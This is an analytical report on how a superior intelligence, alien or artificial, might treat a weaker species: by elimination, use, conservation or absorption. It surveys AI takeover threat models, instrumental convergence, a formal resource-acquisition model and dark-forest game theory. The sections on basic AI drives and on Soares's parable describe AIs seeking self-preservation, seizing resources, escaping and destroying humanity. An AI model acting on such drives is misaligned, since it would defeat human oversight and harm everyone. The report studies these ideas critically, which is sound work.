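# What a superior intelligence would do with a weaker species: elimination, use, conservation or absorption

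## The question and the possible outcomes

Writers on extraterrestrial life and writers on artificial intelligence both ask what happens to a species when it meets something far more capable than itself. Nobody has yet observed such a meeting in which humanity as a whole was the weaker side, so the evidence comes from meetings in which some humans were the stronger side, against other humans or animals, and from thought experiments about beings unlike any on Earth.

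In a New York Times Magazine piece of December 1999, the geographer Jared Diamond recalled how people have behaved on discovering unfamiliar humans, chimpanzees and gorillas. He warned that visitors from space might likewise "kill, infect, dissect, conquer, displace or enslave us", stuff humans for their museums, or pickle human skulls for medical research. He allowed that the astronomers who hope for a friendly conversation could be right. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) quotes the piece at length. Diamond had been more certain in an earlier book, *The Third Chimpanzee*, where he wrote that advanced extraterrestrials "would surely treat us in the same way", according to the quotation site WIST.

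Much of the dispute is over whether "might" or "surely" is the right word. Diamond's list also mixes very different fates, putting displaced peoples, who still exist, alongside dissected gorillas. It includes only bad outcomes, although humans have also set up reserves for gorillas and traded with strangers. A fuller vocabulary helps to distinguish the possible outcomes.

In this report, the stronger party is the more capable side of an encounter and the weaker party is the less capable side, whether they are species, societies or machines. The capability gap is how much more power the stronger party has to bring about what it wants. That power can come from intelligence, technology or organisation, so conquests by people no cleverer than their victims still count as evidence.

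Elimination means that the weaker party ceases to exist, whether or not anyone intended it. Use means that the stronger party keeps the weaker for what it supplies, whether by force (enslavement), by breeding and control (domestication) or by exchange (trade). Conservation means that the stronger party deliberately keeps the weaker in existence, in a reserve, in captivity or under a rule of non-interference. Being left alone can look like conservation from outside, but the weaker party survives because the stronger has no reason to affect it. Absorption means that the weaker party's members or descendants become part of the stronger, and it ceases to be a separate group. Enhancement means that the stronger party raises the weaker's abilities, with or without its consent.

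| Outcome for the weaker party | Do its members survive? | Does it govern itself? | Does it keep its own form? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | No | No | No | A species that dies out when builders clear its habitat |
| Use: enslavement | Yes, while they are useful | No | Yes | Captives who work their captors' mines |
| Use: domestication | Yes, often in great numbers | No | No, breeding changes it | Cattle and pet dogs |
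| Use: trade | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hunters who sell furs to a richer nation's merchants |
| Conservation | Yes | Partly in a reserve, not in captivity | Yes | Animals in a wildlife preserve |
| Being left alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | A sea anemone that a passing diver photographs |
| Absorption | Yes, or their descendants do | Not as a separate group | No | A small people whose grandchildren know only the conqueror's language |
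| Enhancement | Yes | Depends on consent | Less so the further it goes | Humans who learn an alien civilisation's science |

Trade and being left alone get the same three answers, but they differ in why the weaker party survives, which matters once circumstances change. A trading partner is safe while it has something to sell, whereas the safety of a neighbour whom nobody has noticed depends on its having nothing anyone wants.

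Captive seals show the same difficulty. Baum and colleagues repeat the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's remark that people keep seals and sea lions in captivity partly because the animals can balance a rubber ball on their noses. Keeping seals for that reason is use, but a zoo that kept the same seals in the same pool to save their species would be practising conservation. The two cases differ in the kind of value involved. Something has terminal value for whoever wants it for its own sake (Baum and colleagues write "intrinsic value"), and instrumental value for whoever wants it as a means to something else. The performing seal has instrumental value, which it would lose if audiences got bored.

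### A classification made for aliens

Baum and colleagues thought that earlier authors had tended to pick the contact scenario that matched their own hopes or fears. They tried to cover the whole range of scenarios, and sorted them by whether they would be beneficial, neutral or harmful to humanity. They count detection from a distance as contact.

The mildest benefit is mere detection, in which humans learn only that they are not alone. Cooperative aliens might also discuss mathematics and science, give advice on avoiding global catastrophes, or solve problems such as hunger and disease. Humanity could even benefit from hostile aliens if humans or a second alien civilisation defeated them, because the survivors could take apart the enemy's technology to learn how it works. According to the paper, this last scenario suits films better than serious forecasting.

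In most of the neutral cases, humans never notice the aliens, who may be hiding (the zoo hypothesis), unrecognisable, uninterested in talking, or too far away. In the rest, humans notice them but end up indifferent. The signals are the alien equivalent of old television, or the visitors need looking after and become a mild nuisance, like the stranded crew in the film *District 9*.

Baum and colleagues divide harm, their largest category, into intentional and unintentional harm. Unintentional harm may have nothing to do with the aliens' values. Aliens could cause it physically by bringing a disease or an invasive species, by crushing humanity while doing something unrelated, or through incompetence, such as building an artificial intelligence they cannot control, releasing self-replicating probes that run wild, or conducting a physics experiment that ruins part of the galaxy. They could also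 cause it through information alone. A signal might carry something like a computer virus, or biological data that humans then use to make a pathogen, and merely seeing a far superior culture might demoralise human societies so much that they collapse.

Whether aliens would intentionally harm humans depends on their values, and the paper distinguishes two kinds of ethics. Selfish aliens place terminal value only on their own lives or welfare, so they might eat, enslave or attack humans. Universalist aliens place equal terminal value on something, such as life, happiness or knowledge, wherever it occurs.

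Even universalist aliens might harm humanity, because an impartial alien wants the most of whatever it values, and humans may not be an efficient way of getting it. Aliens who value lives for their own sake could destroy humanity and use Earth's resources to support a greater number of other lives. Douglas Adams made a joke of the same logic in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where aliens demolish Earth to make way for a hyperspace bypass. Aliens who value civilisations would prefer, all else equal, to keep this one, but might still strike pre-emptively if they saw it as a danger to the others. Baum and colleagues note that some humans have reasoned similarly. A few people who value ecosystems for their own sake have argued that Earth would be better off with far fewer humans, or none.

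Whether a superior intelligence is selfish or universalist does not determine whether it would treat a weaker species well. A selfish one that enjoys watching humans might keep them permanently, while a universalist one that impartially values happy minds might use the atoms in human bodies to create a larger number of such minds.

All of this matters only if the aliens are stronger than humans, and Baum and colleagues expect them to be much stronger. Humans have had radio for about a century, a tiny fraction of the Earth's age, so any other civilisation that exists now has probably been around much longer. Even a younger one would have to be ahead in the relevant respect, since these aliens, by assumption, can travel or hold a conversation between stars, and humans have not worked out how to do either. If so, contact will go roughly as the aliens want.

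Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, turned the argument from age into a calculation. Suppose that the lifetimes $L$ of technological intelligences follow an exponential distribution with mean $\tau$, so that short-lived ones are common and long-lived ones rare:

$$\Pr(L\mid\tau)=\frac{1}{\tau}\,e^{-L/\tau}$$

An intelligence that lasts ten times as long gives others ten times as long to notice it. The chance of detection should therefore rise in proportion to $L$, and multiplying by $L$ (and rescaling so that the probabilities still add up to one) gives the distribution among detected intelligences:

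$$\Pr(L\mid\tau,\text{detected})=\frac{L}{\tau^{2}}\,e^{-L/\tau}$$

Its mean is $2\tau$, double that of the whole population. Kipping and his co-authors compare this to an old forest, where thousand-year-old trees might make up 1% of all the trees that ever grow but 10% of those standing when someone visits.

Nobody knows $\tau$. The paper averages over its possible values up to some maximum, giving more weight to values consistent with how long humanity has already lasted. It finds that a detected intelligence is more likely than not to be older than humanity if that maximum exceeds about 2.7 times humanity's own age as a detectable civilisation. That threshold is low, at under three centuries counting from the first radio signals.

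The exponential form implies that a civilisation runs the same risk of dying in any year, however old it is. Kipping and colleagues chose it mainly for simplicity, though it describes the lifespans of fossil families fairly well. The inference from age to power is probably weaker than this assumption. A civilisation that is more likely than not older than ours isn't necessarily far more capable, and it may not have advanced for most of its life. For aliens that reach us, having made the trip seems better evidence of their capability than their probable age.

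Baum and colleagues warn against concluding that contact would probably go badly just because the harmful column is the longest of the three. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios, and the length of a column depends on how many variants they thought of and how finely they split them.

### A list made for artificial intelligence

Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, describe one future in which AI systems improve themselves without human help and "can effectively be thought of as an alien civilization", or as a new species. Lists of AI outcomes and lists of alien outcomes differ more than they should if that description is fair.

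The physicist Max Tegmark set out twelve "aftermath" scenarios in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads. Four of the twelve contain no superintelligence. In the egalitarian utopia, humans live alongside cyborgs and uploads (minds that run on computers) with a guaranteed income and no property. In "1984", a human surveillance state bans research that could lead to superintelligence. In "reversion", people return to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish, and in "self-destruction", humanity drives itself extinct by other means before superintelligence is built. In a fifth scenario, the enslaved god, humans control a superintelligence, confining it and living off what it produces.

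That leaves seven in which a superintelligence exists and humans do not control it:

- Libertarian utopia: superintelligences, humans, cyborgs and uploads live in peace because everyone respects property rights.
- Benevolent dictator: the AI runs society under strict rules, and most people are glad of it.
- Protector god: the AI looks after human happiness but hides so well that many people doubt it exists.
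- Gatekeeper: the AI interferes only as far as it must to stop anyone from building another superintelligence, and technological progress stalls for good.
- Zookeeper: the AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.
- Conquerors: the AI judges humans a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources and gets rid of them.
- Descendants: AIs replace humans gently enough that people regard them as worthy children.

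The dictator, the protector, the gatekeeper and the zookeeper all practise conservation, but they differ in how much self-government they leave to humans and in whether humans know about the arrangement. "Descendants" is harder to classify. It counts as elimination by the three tests in the table, since no humans remain at the end, but it is closer to absorption for anyone who regards the machines as humanity's offspring.

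Tegmark offers his scenarios as options to choose among. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Survey* explains that he wants readers to ask what they want to happen, instead of asking what will happen as if the future were fixed. Baum and colleagues were preparing for events that humans might have little say in. Neither list can be used to estimate odds, so Tegmark's four cases of conservation against one or two of elimination don't show that he is an optimist.

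The different purposes also help explain the gaps. None of Tegmark's twelve worlds has machines that put humans to work or breed them. His list also omits accidental elimination, because his conquerors decide to remove humanity, and it omits plain indifference. Other writers on AI have considered indifference. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, thinks a superintelligence might ignore people the way people ignore the bacteria in their gut, and suspects that this is more likely than malice or active benevolence.

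Baum and colleagues include many scenarios of accident and indifference, but none of full absorption and none in which aliens govern humans for the humans' own good. The only enhancement they describe is useful advice, and the only conservation is by aliens who observe humans while staying hidden. They briefly mention trade and domestication, imagining aliens who sell their products to humans, keep humans as pets or have them mine raw materials, and add that this could be good or bad for humans depending on the methods.

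Both lists include a case in which the weaker side prevails, the failed invasion in one and the enslaved god in the other. Neither fits any row of the table, because the table assumes that the stronger side prevails.

### Outcomes in sequence and in combination

The outcomes in the table can also follow one another. Captors who work a people so hard that deaths outnumber births begin with use and end with elimination, though they may never have wanted to eliminate them.

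*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a longer scenario of this type. It covers only events that kill all or almost all humans, a narrower subject than Tegmark's. Like the 2011 paper, it divides harm by intention, and it subdivides the intentional cases by whether states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself intend the harm. In its unintentional case, robots gain legal rights and join the workforce as legal persons. They outcompete humans at nearly every job and become the main producers and consumers of goods. Land then earns more from solar panels than from crops, so farming dwindles and most humans starve. The machines kill some violent protesters, but nobody sets out to destroy humanity. Humans begin as the machines' trading partners and die because they run out of things to trade. The scenario is not evidence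 of how likely such a decline is, but each step follows from the one before without any change in the machines' goals.

Conservation can give way to elimination if the stronger party's goals change. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a path to extinction in which an AI's goals fit human well-being at first and later drift away from it.

Several outcomes can also occur at once. Baum and colleagues assume for most of their paper that the aliens act as one, but they point out that humans certainly would not. An alien civilisation might change course after a shift of power in its leadership, or several of its factions might each approach Earth with different aims. Humans, for example, shoot some wolves, protect others in reserves, and share their homes with the domesticated descendants of still others. Any stronger party with more than one mind in it may likewise treat a weaker species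 in several ways.

Disagreement about which outcome to expect stems largely from four questions. The first is what the stronger party wants, since its wishes will probably decide the outcome. The second is whether a stronger party that values the weaker one's survival for its own sake, but only very slightly, would make the sacrifices needed to let it live. The third is whether concern for the weak grows with intelligence. People assume it does when they expect any star-faring species to respect other cultures, but *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) finds that hope hard to reconcile with the last few millennia on Earth. The fourth is whether precedents from Earth, including those on Diamond's list, apply to minds that came about in some other way.

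## Elimination as a side effect

A stronger party could eliminate a weaker one without hating or fearing it. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy. A weaker species uses both, and its members' bodies contain both. If the stronger party places no value on the weaker species, it has a reason to take these resources even if doing so kills the species.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro illustrated the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008) with a robot that wants only to play chess well. More computing power would help it, and so would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a motive to break into computers and rob banks, according to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). It also has a motive to act quickly, because the earlier it takes resources, the longer it can use them and keep others from using them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro listed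 the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and added that an agent seeking them has no built-in concern for whom it hurts. The robot isn't malicious, but its designers gave it only one goal, and that goal doesn't rule out robbing banks.

### Why intelligence might not help

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The thesis is a reply to the objection that anything clever enough to overpower humanity would be too wise to destroy it for the sake of chess.

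The argument depends heavily on that definition. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that any fully rational being would act on, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

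The orthogonality thesis has some minor exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which minds are possible, and a possible mind may never exist, so it removes a reason for feeling safe but doesn't predict that anyone will die. Bostrom expects aliens to have fairly recognisable motives, because evolution would have shaped them to care about food, injury and offspring, and perhaps about cooperation if they were social. He thinks an artificial mind need not care about any of this, and that it would be easier to build one that only wants to calculate the digits of pi than one with human values.

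The prediction comes from a second thesis, instrumental convergence. It holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims, because those aims are useful for many final goals in many situations. Bostrom's examples are staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. An agent that counts grains of sand and one that calculates pi have different final goals, but both could use the same energy and computers.

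Bostrom thinks that even a superintelligence without rivals would not soon have enough resources. It would have no reason to pile up wealth for status, as people often do, but advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backup systems and defences. The technology would also make resources easier to obtain, because a single self-replicating probe could start the settlement of a large part of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to build computers that plan the planet's future.

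His most extreme case is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use spare resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if using resources carries no penalty and the agent has no better use for them, it never stops. This assumes that the agent pursues every gain in certainty, however tiny, since one content with "almost certainly 32" would stop checking.

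### A formal model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares expressed the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Their model universe consists of $n$ separate regions, and each region $i$ has a state $s_i$. At each step the agent divides its stock of resources among the regions. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it has put there. Its actions change the region's state and may use up resources or produce new ones. Resources include energy and matter, but also technologies and the means of travelling to regions previously out of reach.

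The agent gives each region a score and adds the scores up:

$$U(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_i(s_i)$$

The agent then chooses the feasible plan whose final state has the highest total. Let $h$ be the region where humans live, and suppose the agent is indifferent to what happens there, so $U_h$ is constant.

The theorems concern what the paper calls a "cheap lunch", a plan for a region that returns more resources than it uses, as building solar panels does in the long run. If such a plan exists for region $h$ and the agent can carry it out without disturbing its best plan for everywhere else, then at least one of the agent's best plans takes resources from $h$, since the agent loses nothing by doing so. This is a weak result, because another equally good plan might leave the region alone.

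The next theorem closes that gap. Let $u$ be the best score the agent can get from all the other regions without using anything from region $h$. If the resources of $h$ would allow it to score more than $u$ in those other regions, every one of its best plans takes something from $h$. This is because the score from $h$ itself is the same under every plan, so only the scores from the other regions matter, and some plan that uses resources from $h$ beats every plan that doesn't.

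A further theorem covers an agent that cares a little. Let $\Delta u_h$ be the difference, in the agent's eyes, between the best and worst states the region could be in. The agent still takes something from $h$ if

$$U_{\text{elsewhere}}(\text{using the resources of } h) > u+\Delta u_h .$$

Suppose the agent can score 100 points elsewhere if it leaves the human region alone and 103 if it uses the region. If the best and worst outcomes for the region differ by 2 points, the agent takes something from it. If they differ by 5, the theorem doesn't determine what the agent will do.

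An agent that removed only one lump of coal from the human region would satisfy the theorems, so they don't show that it would kill everyone. To show how much an agent might take, Benson-Tilsen and Soares add a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of $m$ cells containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it a unit of energy and leaves a permanent X. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

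If the agent is indifferent to region $h$, and the other regions start with at least $m$ zeros, every best plan burns all the cells in $h$ or all but one, roughly because the energy could always turn another 0 somewhere into a 1. If the agent cares about $h$, it turns cells there into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, anyone living in the region who was attached to its original pattern of 0s and 1s loses out.

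These results depend on several assumptions. The agent always finds the best plan, which the paper acknowledges would take something close to omniscience. It cares only about how things end up, so it cannot have a rule against taking what belongs to others. It values each region separately. It stands outside the universe it acts on, and other agents matter only as part of what it predicts. In the Bit Universe, it wants enough to use up everything the region can supply.

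Taking resources must also gain the agent more than it uses up. The physicist Frank Tipler claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundance elsewhere is not enough, because the agent can take the asteroids and the Earth as well. Tipler would have to show that stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields, which they find implausible because the planet has so much sunlight and living matter. They accept that an agent would trade with humans as long as it gained more from trade than from force.

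### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

Soares and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took the argument to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Its Favorite Things*, an online companion to one of the book's chapters, identifies two points as central to their case. The first is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so a superintelligence would not keep them for their usefulness. The second is that it is unlikely to care about them even slightly, and so unlikely to keep them for their own sake.

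In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call their values cosmopolitan, meaning that they would welcome a future full of minds very unlike their own. But they argue that most possible minds don't share these values, and that a superintelligence without them would probably take so many resources that no other civilisation could exist in its part of the universe.

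In a parable by Soares in the same piece, some engineers reassure one another that their AI will have complex values and won't be obsessed with one thing. The AI escapes, burns humanity and the rest of the biosphere for fuel, and takes apart other stars, including those of young alien civilisations. It uses the energy to fill galaxies with endlessly varied, unwatched puppet shows, which satisfy some odd drives left over from its training.

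An agent can have a thousand goals and still have none that includes the weaker species, as one of the engineers unwittingly explains. Humans who settled the universe would fill galaxy after galaxy with different kinds of happy people, but would never set one galaxy aside for titanium cubes. Humans would look obsessed to something that wanted titanium cubes.

This seems right, but the claim about most possible minds is less convincing as a forecast, because developers don't pick minds at random. They train AI systems on human writing and try to make them behave well. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those efforts to fail, and their conclusion depends much more on that expectation than on how many possible minds there are.

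### Replacement by something better

A stronger party might destroy humanity even if it valued human lives as much as its own. The universalist aliens described by Baum and colleagues could do so if humans were an inefficient way of producing what they value. In *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter*, Baum (2010) had already listed one civilisation destroying the other as a possible outcome when at least one is universalist.

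Suppose that Earth's resources produce an amount of value $V_h$ with humans on the planet and $V_r$ with their replacements, and that the changeover destroys an amount $C$, which includes the harm of all the deaths. A civilisation that wants the greatest total would replace humanity if

$$V_r-C>V_h .$$

Humanity suffers $C$ once, while the benefits of a more efficient population could last for millions of years. A patient civilisation might therefore accept a terrible changeover to gain a modest improvement.

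Baum and colleagues think people associate universalism with peace because humans are so alike. War makes nearly everyone less happy, and no nation is much better than another at turning food and sunlight into happiness. The difference between species could be enormous. Baum and colleagues doubt that aliens who valued civilisations would destroy ours to make room for more, since humanity is well adapted to its environment. This is only mildly reassuring, because humans are adapted to the Earth as it is, and an advanced civilisation could rebuild it.

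In *The Ethics of Outer Space*, Baum applies this reasoning to what humans should do. If the aliens are more advanced, the best consequences might come from humanity giving way to them, or even committing "some form of civilizational suicide" to make room. Many people would see this conclusion as an objection to judging actions by their consequences.

A universalist is dangerous in this way only if it also tries to maximise a total. An impartial being might still think it wrong to kill one person to make room for two, or might value existing people more than those who could replace them.

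### Species that humans eliminated

Humans have long been the stronger party in their dealings with other large animals. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reviews the losses of roughly the last 50,000 years. Of 57 species of land-dwelling plant-eaters with an average adult weight of at least a tonne, 11 survived to the year 1000. The survivors were three species of elephant, four species of rhinoceros, the common hippopotamus, the giraffe and two species of wild cattle. Giant ground sloths, giant armadillos and many relatives of the elephant died out. Losses were moderate in tropical Africa and southern Asia, heavier in the Americas and nearly total in Australasia. Very few mammal species weighing between 1 and 9 kilograms disappeared.

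The climate was also changing, and researchers have argued for decades about which cause mattered more. Svenning and colleagues find little evidence that climate had a major influence. The extinctions affected every kind of environment from the Arctic to the tropics, and they happened at very different times in different places. Varied communities of large animals had been normal for at least 30 million years before the extinctions. Most plants, invertebrates and small vertebrates survived, but a climate change severe enough to kill the largest animals everywhere should have killed many of these as well.

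*Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses the genomes of 139 living species of large animal to infer how numerous their ancestors were. Populations declined in 91% of these species, even though the loss of competitors might have let them grow. The largest species declined most. Declines became universal between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, a pattern that fits the spread of humans better than the climate. The study estimates that the total number of large animals, their combined weight and the energy passing through them all fell by 92–95% over 50,000 years.

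Some researchers still think climate contributed to the extinctions. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* cites evidence that environmental change affected how vulnerable species were, but notes that few of the extinctions have been directly dated, which makes them hard to match to either human arrivals or changes in climate. Human pressure seems to have been the main cause, though it may have finished off some populations that a changing climate had already weakened.

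These extinctions don't fit the argument from indifference perfectly, because humans relied on the animals for food and materials, and the largest ones often dominate prehistoric art. Svenning and colleagues remark that being important to people seems to have harmed these animals. Their fate is closer to Bostrom's point, in a footnote, that humans are themselves physical resources. Hunters who depended on an animal had no reason to want it extinct, so this was still elimination without intent.

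Other species that were of little use to humans disappeared too. Large dung beetles, which humans presumably did not target, died out along with the animals they depended on, as did scavenging birds and a large vampire bat.

Habitat loss is an even closer parallel, since a farmer who clears a forest wants the land and may have no interest in what lives there. Baum and colleagues compare it to aliens who crush humanity during an unrelated manoeuvre. They write that people would generally prefer not to cause extinctions but often put other things first, and in many cases don't learn that an endangered species was there until it is gone.

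Habitat loss is not the only threat to large animals, though. In much of the Global South, according to Svenning and colleagues, the animals often disappear before their habitat does, leaving standing forests without their larger vertebrates. They calculate that about 47% of living mammal species weighing 10 kilograms or more are threatened with extinction from any cause, and that a further 12% are close to being threatened.

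### When a condition is missing

The argument holds only if the two parties need some of the same things, the stronger one keeps expanding, and its values don't restrain it.

If the two species' needs don't overlap, the stronger one has no reason to interfere, and the weaker one survives. Baum and colleagues suggest that aliens might be unable to digest life from Earth because its molecules have the wrong handedness. That would protect humans from being eaten, but not from losing sunlight or land to the aliens. Better technology also tends to create new overlaps. Solar panels have given people a new use for desert land.

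If the stronger party doesn't expand, the damage is limited to what it already uses, though even that could be fatal to a species with nowhere else to live. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions the unusual case of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Bostrom allows that an agent may also stop acquiring resources if it lacks the technology to do so with little effort, or if equally powerful agents have already claimed what is within reach.

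Baum and colleagues have a more general reason for expecting restraint from aliens. If exponential growth across the galaxy were sustainable, humans would probably have noticed a civilisation doing it. The civilisations that still exist are therefore likely to be ones that learned to live within the resources they had, and these have less need of Earth. An important exception they describe is a "maximally expansive" civilisation, which grows as fast as it sustainably can and consumes whatever it reaches. The expansion Bostrom describes is similar, because the speed of light keeps its long-run growth well below exponential. The lack of visible alien expansion also gives little reason to expect restraint from a machine built on Earth, which would not have to cross the galaxy to reach anyone.

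The remaining condition is that the stronger party has no values that would hold it back. Such values have sometimes reversed a decline. Europe's grey wolves have increased by more than 1,800% since the early 1960s, even though Europeans still need land and are still able to shoot wolves. Svenning and colleagues attribute the recovery of the continent's large animals to greater tolerance.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that writers on AI have assumed this condition instead of proving it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Showing that power is useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will seek it, let alone that it will do so even if the result is a catastrophe for everyone else. Showing that an AI's values will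 be slightly wrong isn't enough either, since an AI that cared a little too much about green tea would be no danger. The AI would have to care far too little about humans, or care about some other goal strongly enough to outweigh its concern for them.

Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give every living human tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, because an answer in conversation doesn't show what a system would do if it had the power to act. Thorstad also notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to say so. His logical point is stronger, and the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares doesn't contradict it, because they assume that their agent is indifferent. But the titanium cubes example limits his point, since having many goals keeps Thorstad out of the bank only because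 some of them concern other people.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thinks this idea may not allow many predictions, except about agents within reach of absolute power. A species facing a far more capable intelligence would be dealing with such an agent.

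## Elimination of a future rival

A stronger party might also deliberately destroy a weaker one because it fears that the weaker one may not stay weak. It could do this even if it is not cruel and the two are not yet competing for anything.

### The dark forest argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. The novel compares the universe to a forest at night, full of armed hunters who keep quiet and shoot anyone they find. The comparison rests on four premises.

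One premise of the argument for eliminating a future rival is that every civilisation puts its own survival first. Dam (2026) defends a similar premise in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, arguing that survival is the only aim one can assume in agents that have survived. That seems too strong, since a civilisation with no neighbours might last a long time without caring much about survival.

Resources are also finite while civilisations keep growing, so even distant ones will eventually be rivals. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, doubts that this matters for now, because anyone able to live aboard starships must have learned to recycle almost everything and could mine asteroids instead of inhabited planets. But the argument for elimination doesn't depend much on scarcity, because a civilisation that needs nothing from its neighbours may still fear them.

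Civilisations also cannot verify each other's intentions, which creates what Liu calls a chain of suspicion. Even if two civilisations are both peaceful, neither can be sure that the other is, or that the other trusts it, and so on. According to the news site Mind Matters (2021), even benevolent civilisations might therefore attack before finding out whether the other is hostile.

Finally, technology can advance suddenly. A civilisation that looks harmless when its neighbour first sees it may be dangerous by the time the neighbour can react, and it could do serious damage without fully catching up. Korhonen calculates that a one-tonne probe travelling at half the speed of light would strike with the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the estimated yield of all the nuclear weapons on Earth.

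If the premises are true, weakness does not protect a species, because a stronger neighbour will regard it as temporary. But whether a strike is wise also depends on whether it would work and what would happen to the striker afterwards.

### Models of the decision to strike

In the newest paper to treat the argument as a game, Dam asks what a civilisation should do when it has found one neighbour but can't be sure there are no others. Ten of the sixteen other treatments of the decision that Dam examined have a fixed list of players. In Dam's model, the civilisation wants to survive for as many time steps as possible. Parties it hasn't noticed may attack it, help it or destroy the neighbour, and their choice may depend on what the civilisation does.

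Suppose that striking would give the civilisation $m$ more expected steps than doing nothing, provided no stranger intervened. Let $a$ be its chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it, and $n$ the number of steps it considers after the first. Let $w$ be the probability that a stranger intervenes. Striking is the better choice, whatever the civilisation believes about the strangers, only if

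$$w\le\frac{m}{m+a(n-1)} .$$

The term $a(n-1)$ is the upper limit on what a civilisation could lose by striking. The loss approaches this limit if strangers would kill the civilisation for striking but would have protected it if it had held back.

In Dam's example, a neighbour is certain to attack in every later step. Over three steps in total, the civilisation expects to be present for 2.63 if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. The threshold is then 44.5%. With two hundred later steps, the threshold falls to 3.9%, but it stays near 47% if strangers never help.

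Above the threshold, striking may still be right, depending on what the strangers are like. The threshold for doing nothing is always below one half, so the result doesn't favour peace, but it means nobody can justify a strike by considering only the victim.

Other work from 2026 differs on how widely the dark forest applies. By Dam's account, Kwan Hong Tan simulated civilisations entering and leaving a galaxy, and found that a dark forest emerges only under some conditions. Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, analyse several games based on Liu's novels. In one that Dam describes, many civilisations want a planet destroyed, but each would rather another carried out the strike. As their number grows, the probability that at least one strikes approaches $1-c/v$, where $c$ is the cost of striking and $v$ the benefit. If the cost is a tenth of the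 benefit, the probability approaches 90%.

An earlier model by Otto Kuusela and Debraj Roy (2024) comes closest to the case of a strong party facing a weak one. According to Dam's summary, a strong civilisation in this model may attack a growing one if it expects to be overtaken and is unsure of the other's intentions. Attacks arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target, which makes attacking look safer than it probably would be.

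Jebari and Asker (2024) are more hopeful in *Saved by the Dark Forest*. They argue that if humanity found one civilisation nearby, there would probably be many others it hadn't found, and something must be preventing them from destroying one another. Humanity could then expect the same protection and would not need to strike first. However, Jebari and Asker leave open what provides this protection. If other civilisations survive only by hiding well, humanity isn't protected, because it has been broadcasting for a century.

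They were responding to a bleaker argument that Jebari had helped to make. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) doubted that humans could translate an alien language, and compared first contact to a Cold War game in which attacking is less risky for a player unsure what the other will do. But they thought it might be premature to conclude that humanity should strike first.

### The commitment problem

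Better translation would not remove the danger, because a weaker party that can explain its intentions perfectly still can't guarantee they will last. In his 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides want. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the puzzle with two imaginary countries. If Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville, both would do better to divide whatever is in dispute roughly 80 to 20 than to fight over it. Fearon's two main explanations are that states have private information about their strength and resolve, which they may misrepresent, and that they can't commit to keeping an agreement.

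Suppose that Weakville is growing, and that in twenty years it, rather than Strongland, will have an 80% chance of winning a war. It would then want a new division. It may sincerely promise not to ask for one, but no court could enforce the promise, and different people may be in charge by then. Strongland may therefore prefer to fight while it is still likely to win. Fearon attributes such preventive wars to the inability to commit rather than to the growth itself, because the two countries would have no need to fight if Weakville could guarantee that it would keep its promise.

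Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks. In Dam's summary, a declining state fights a rising one if power shifts within a single period by more than the two sides would save by avoiding war. Slow growth is less dangerous than a sudden leap because the declining side can keep adjusting the bargain.

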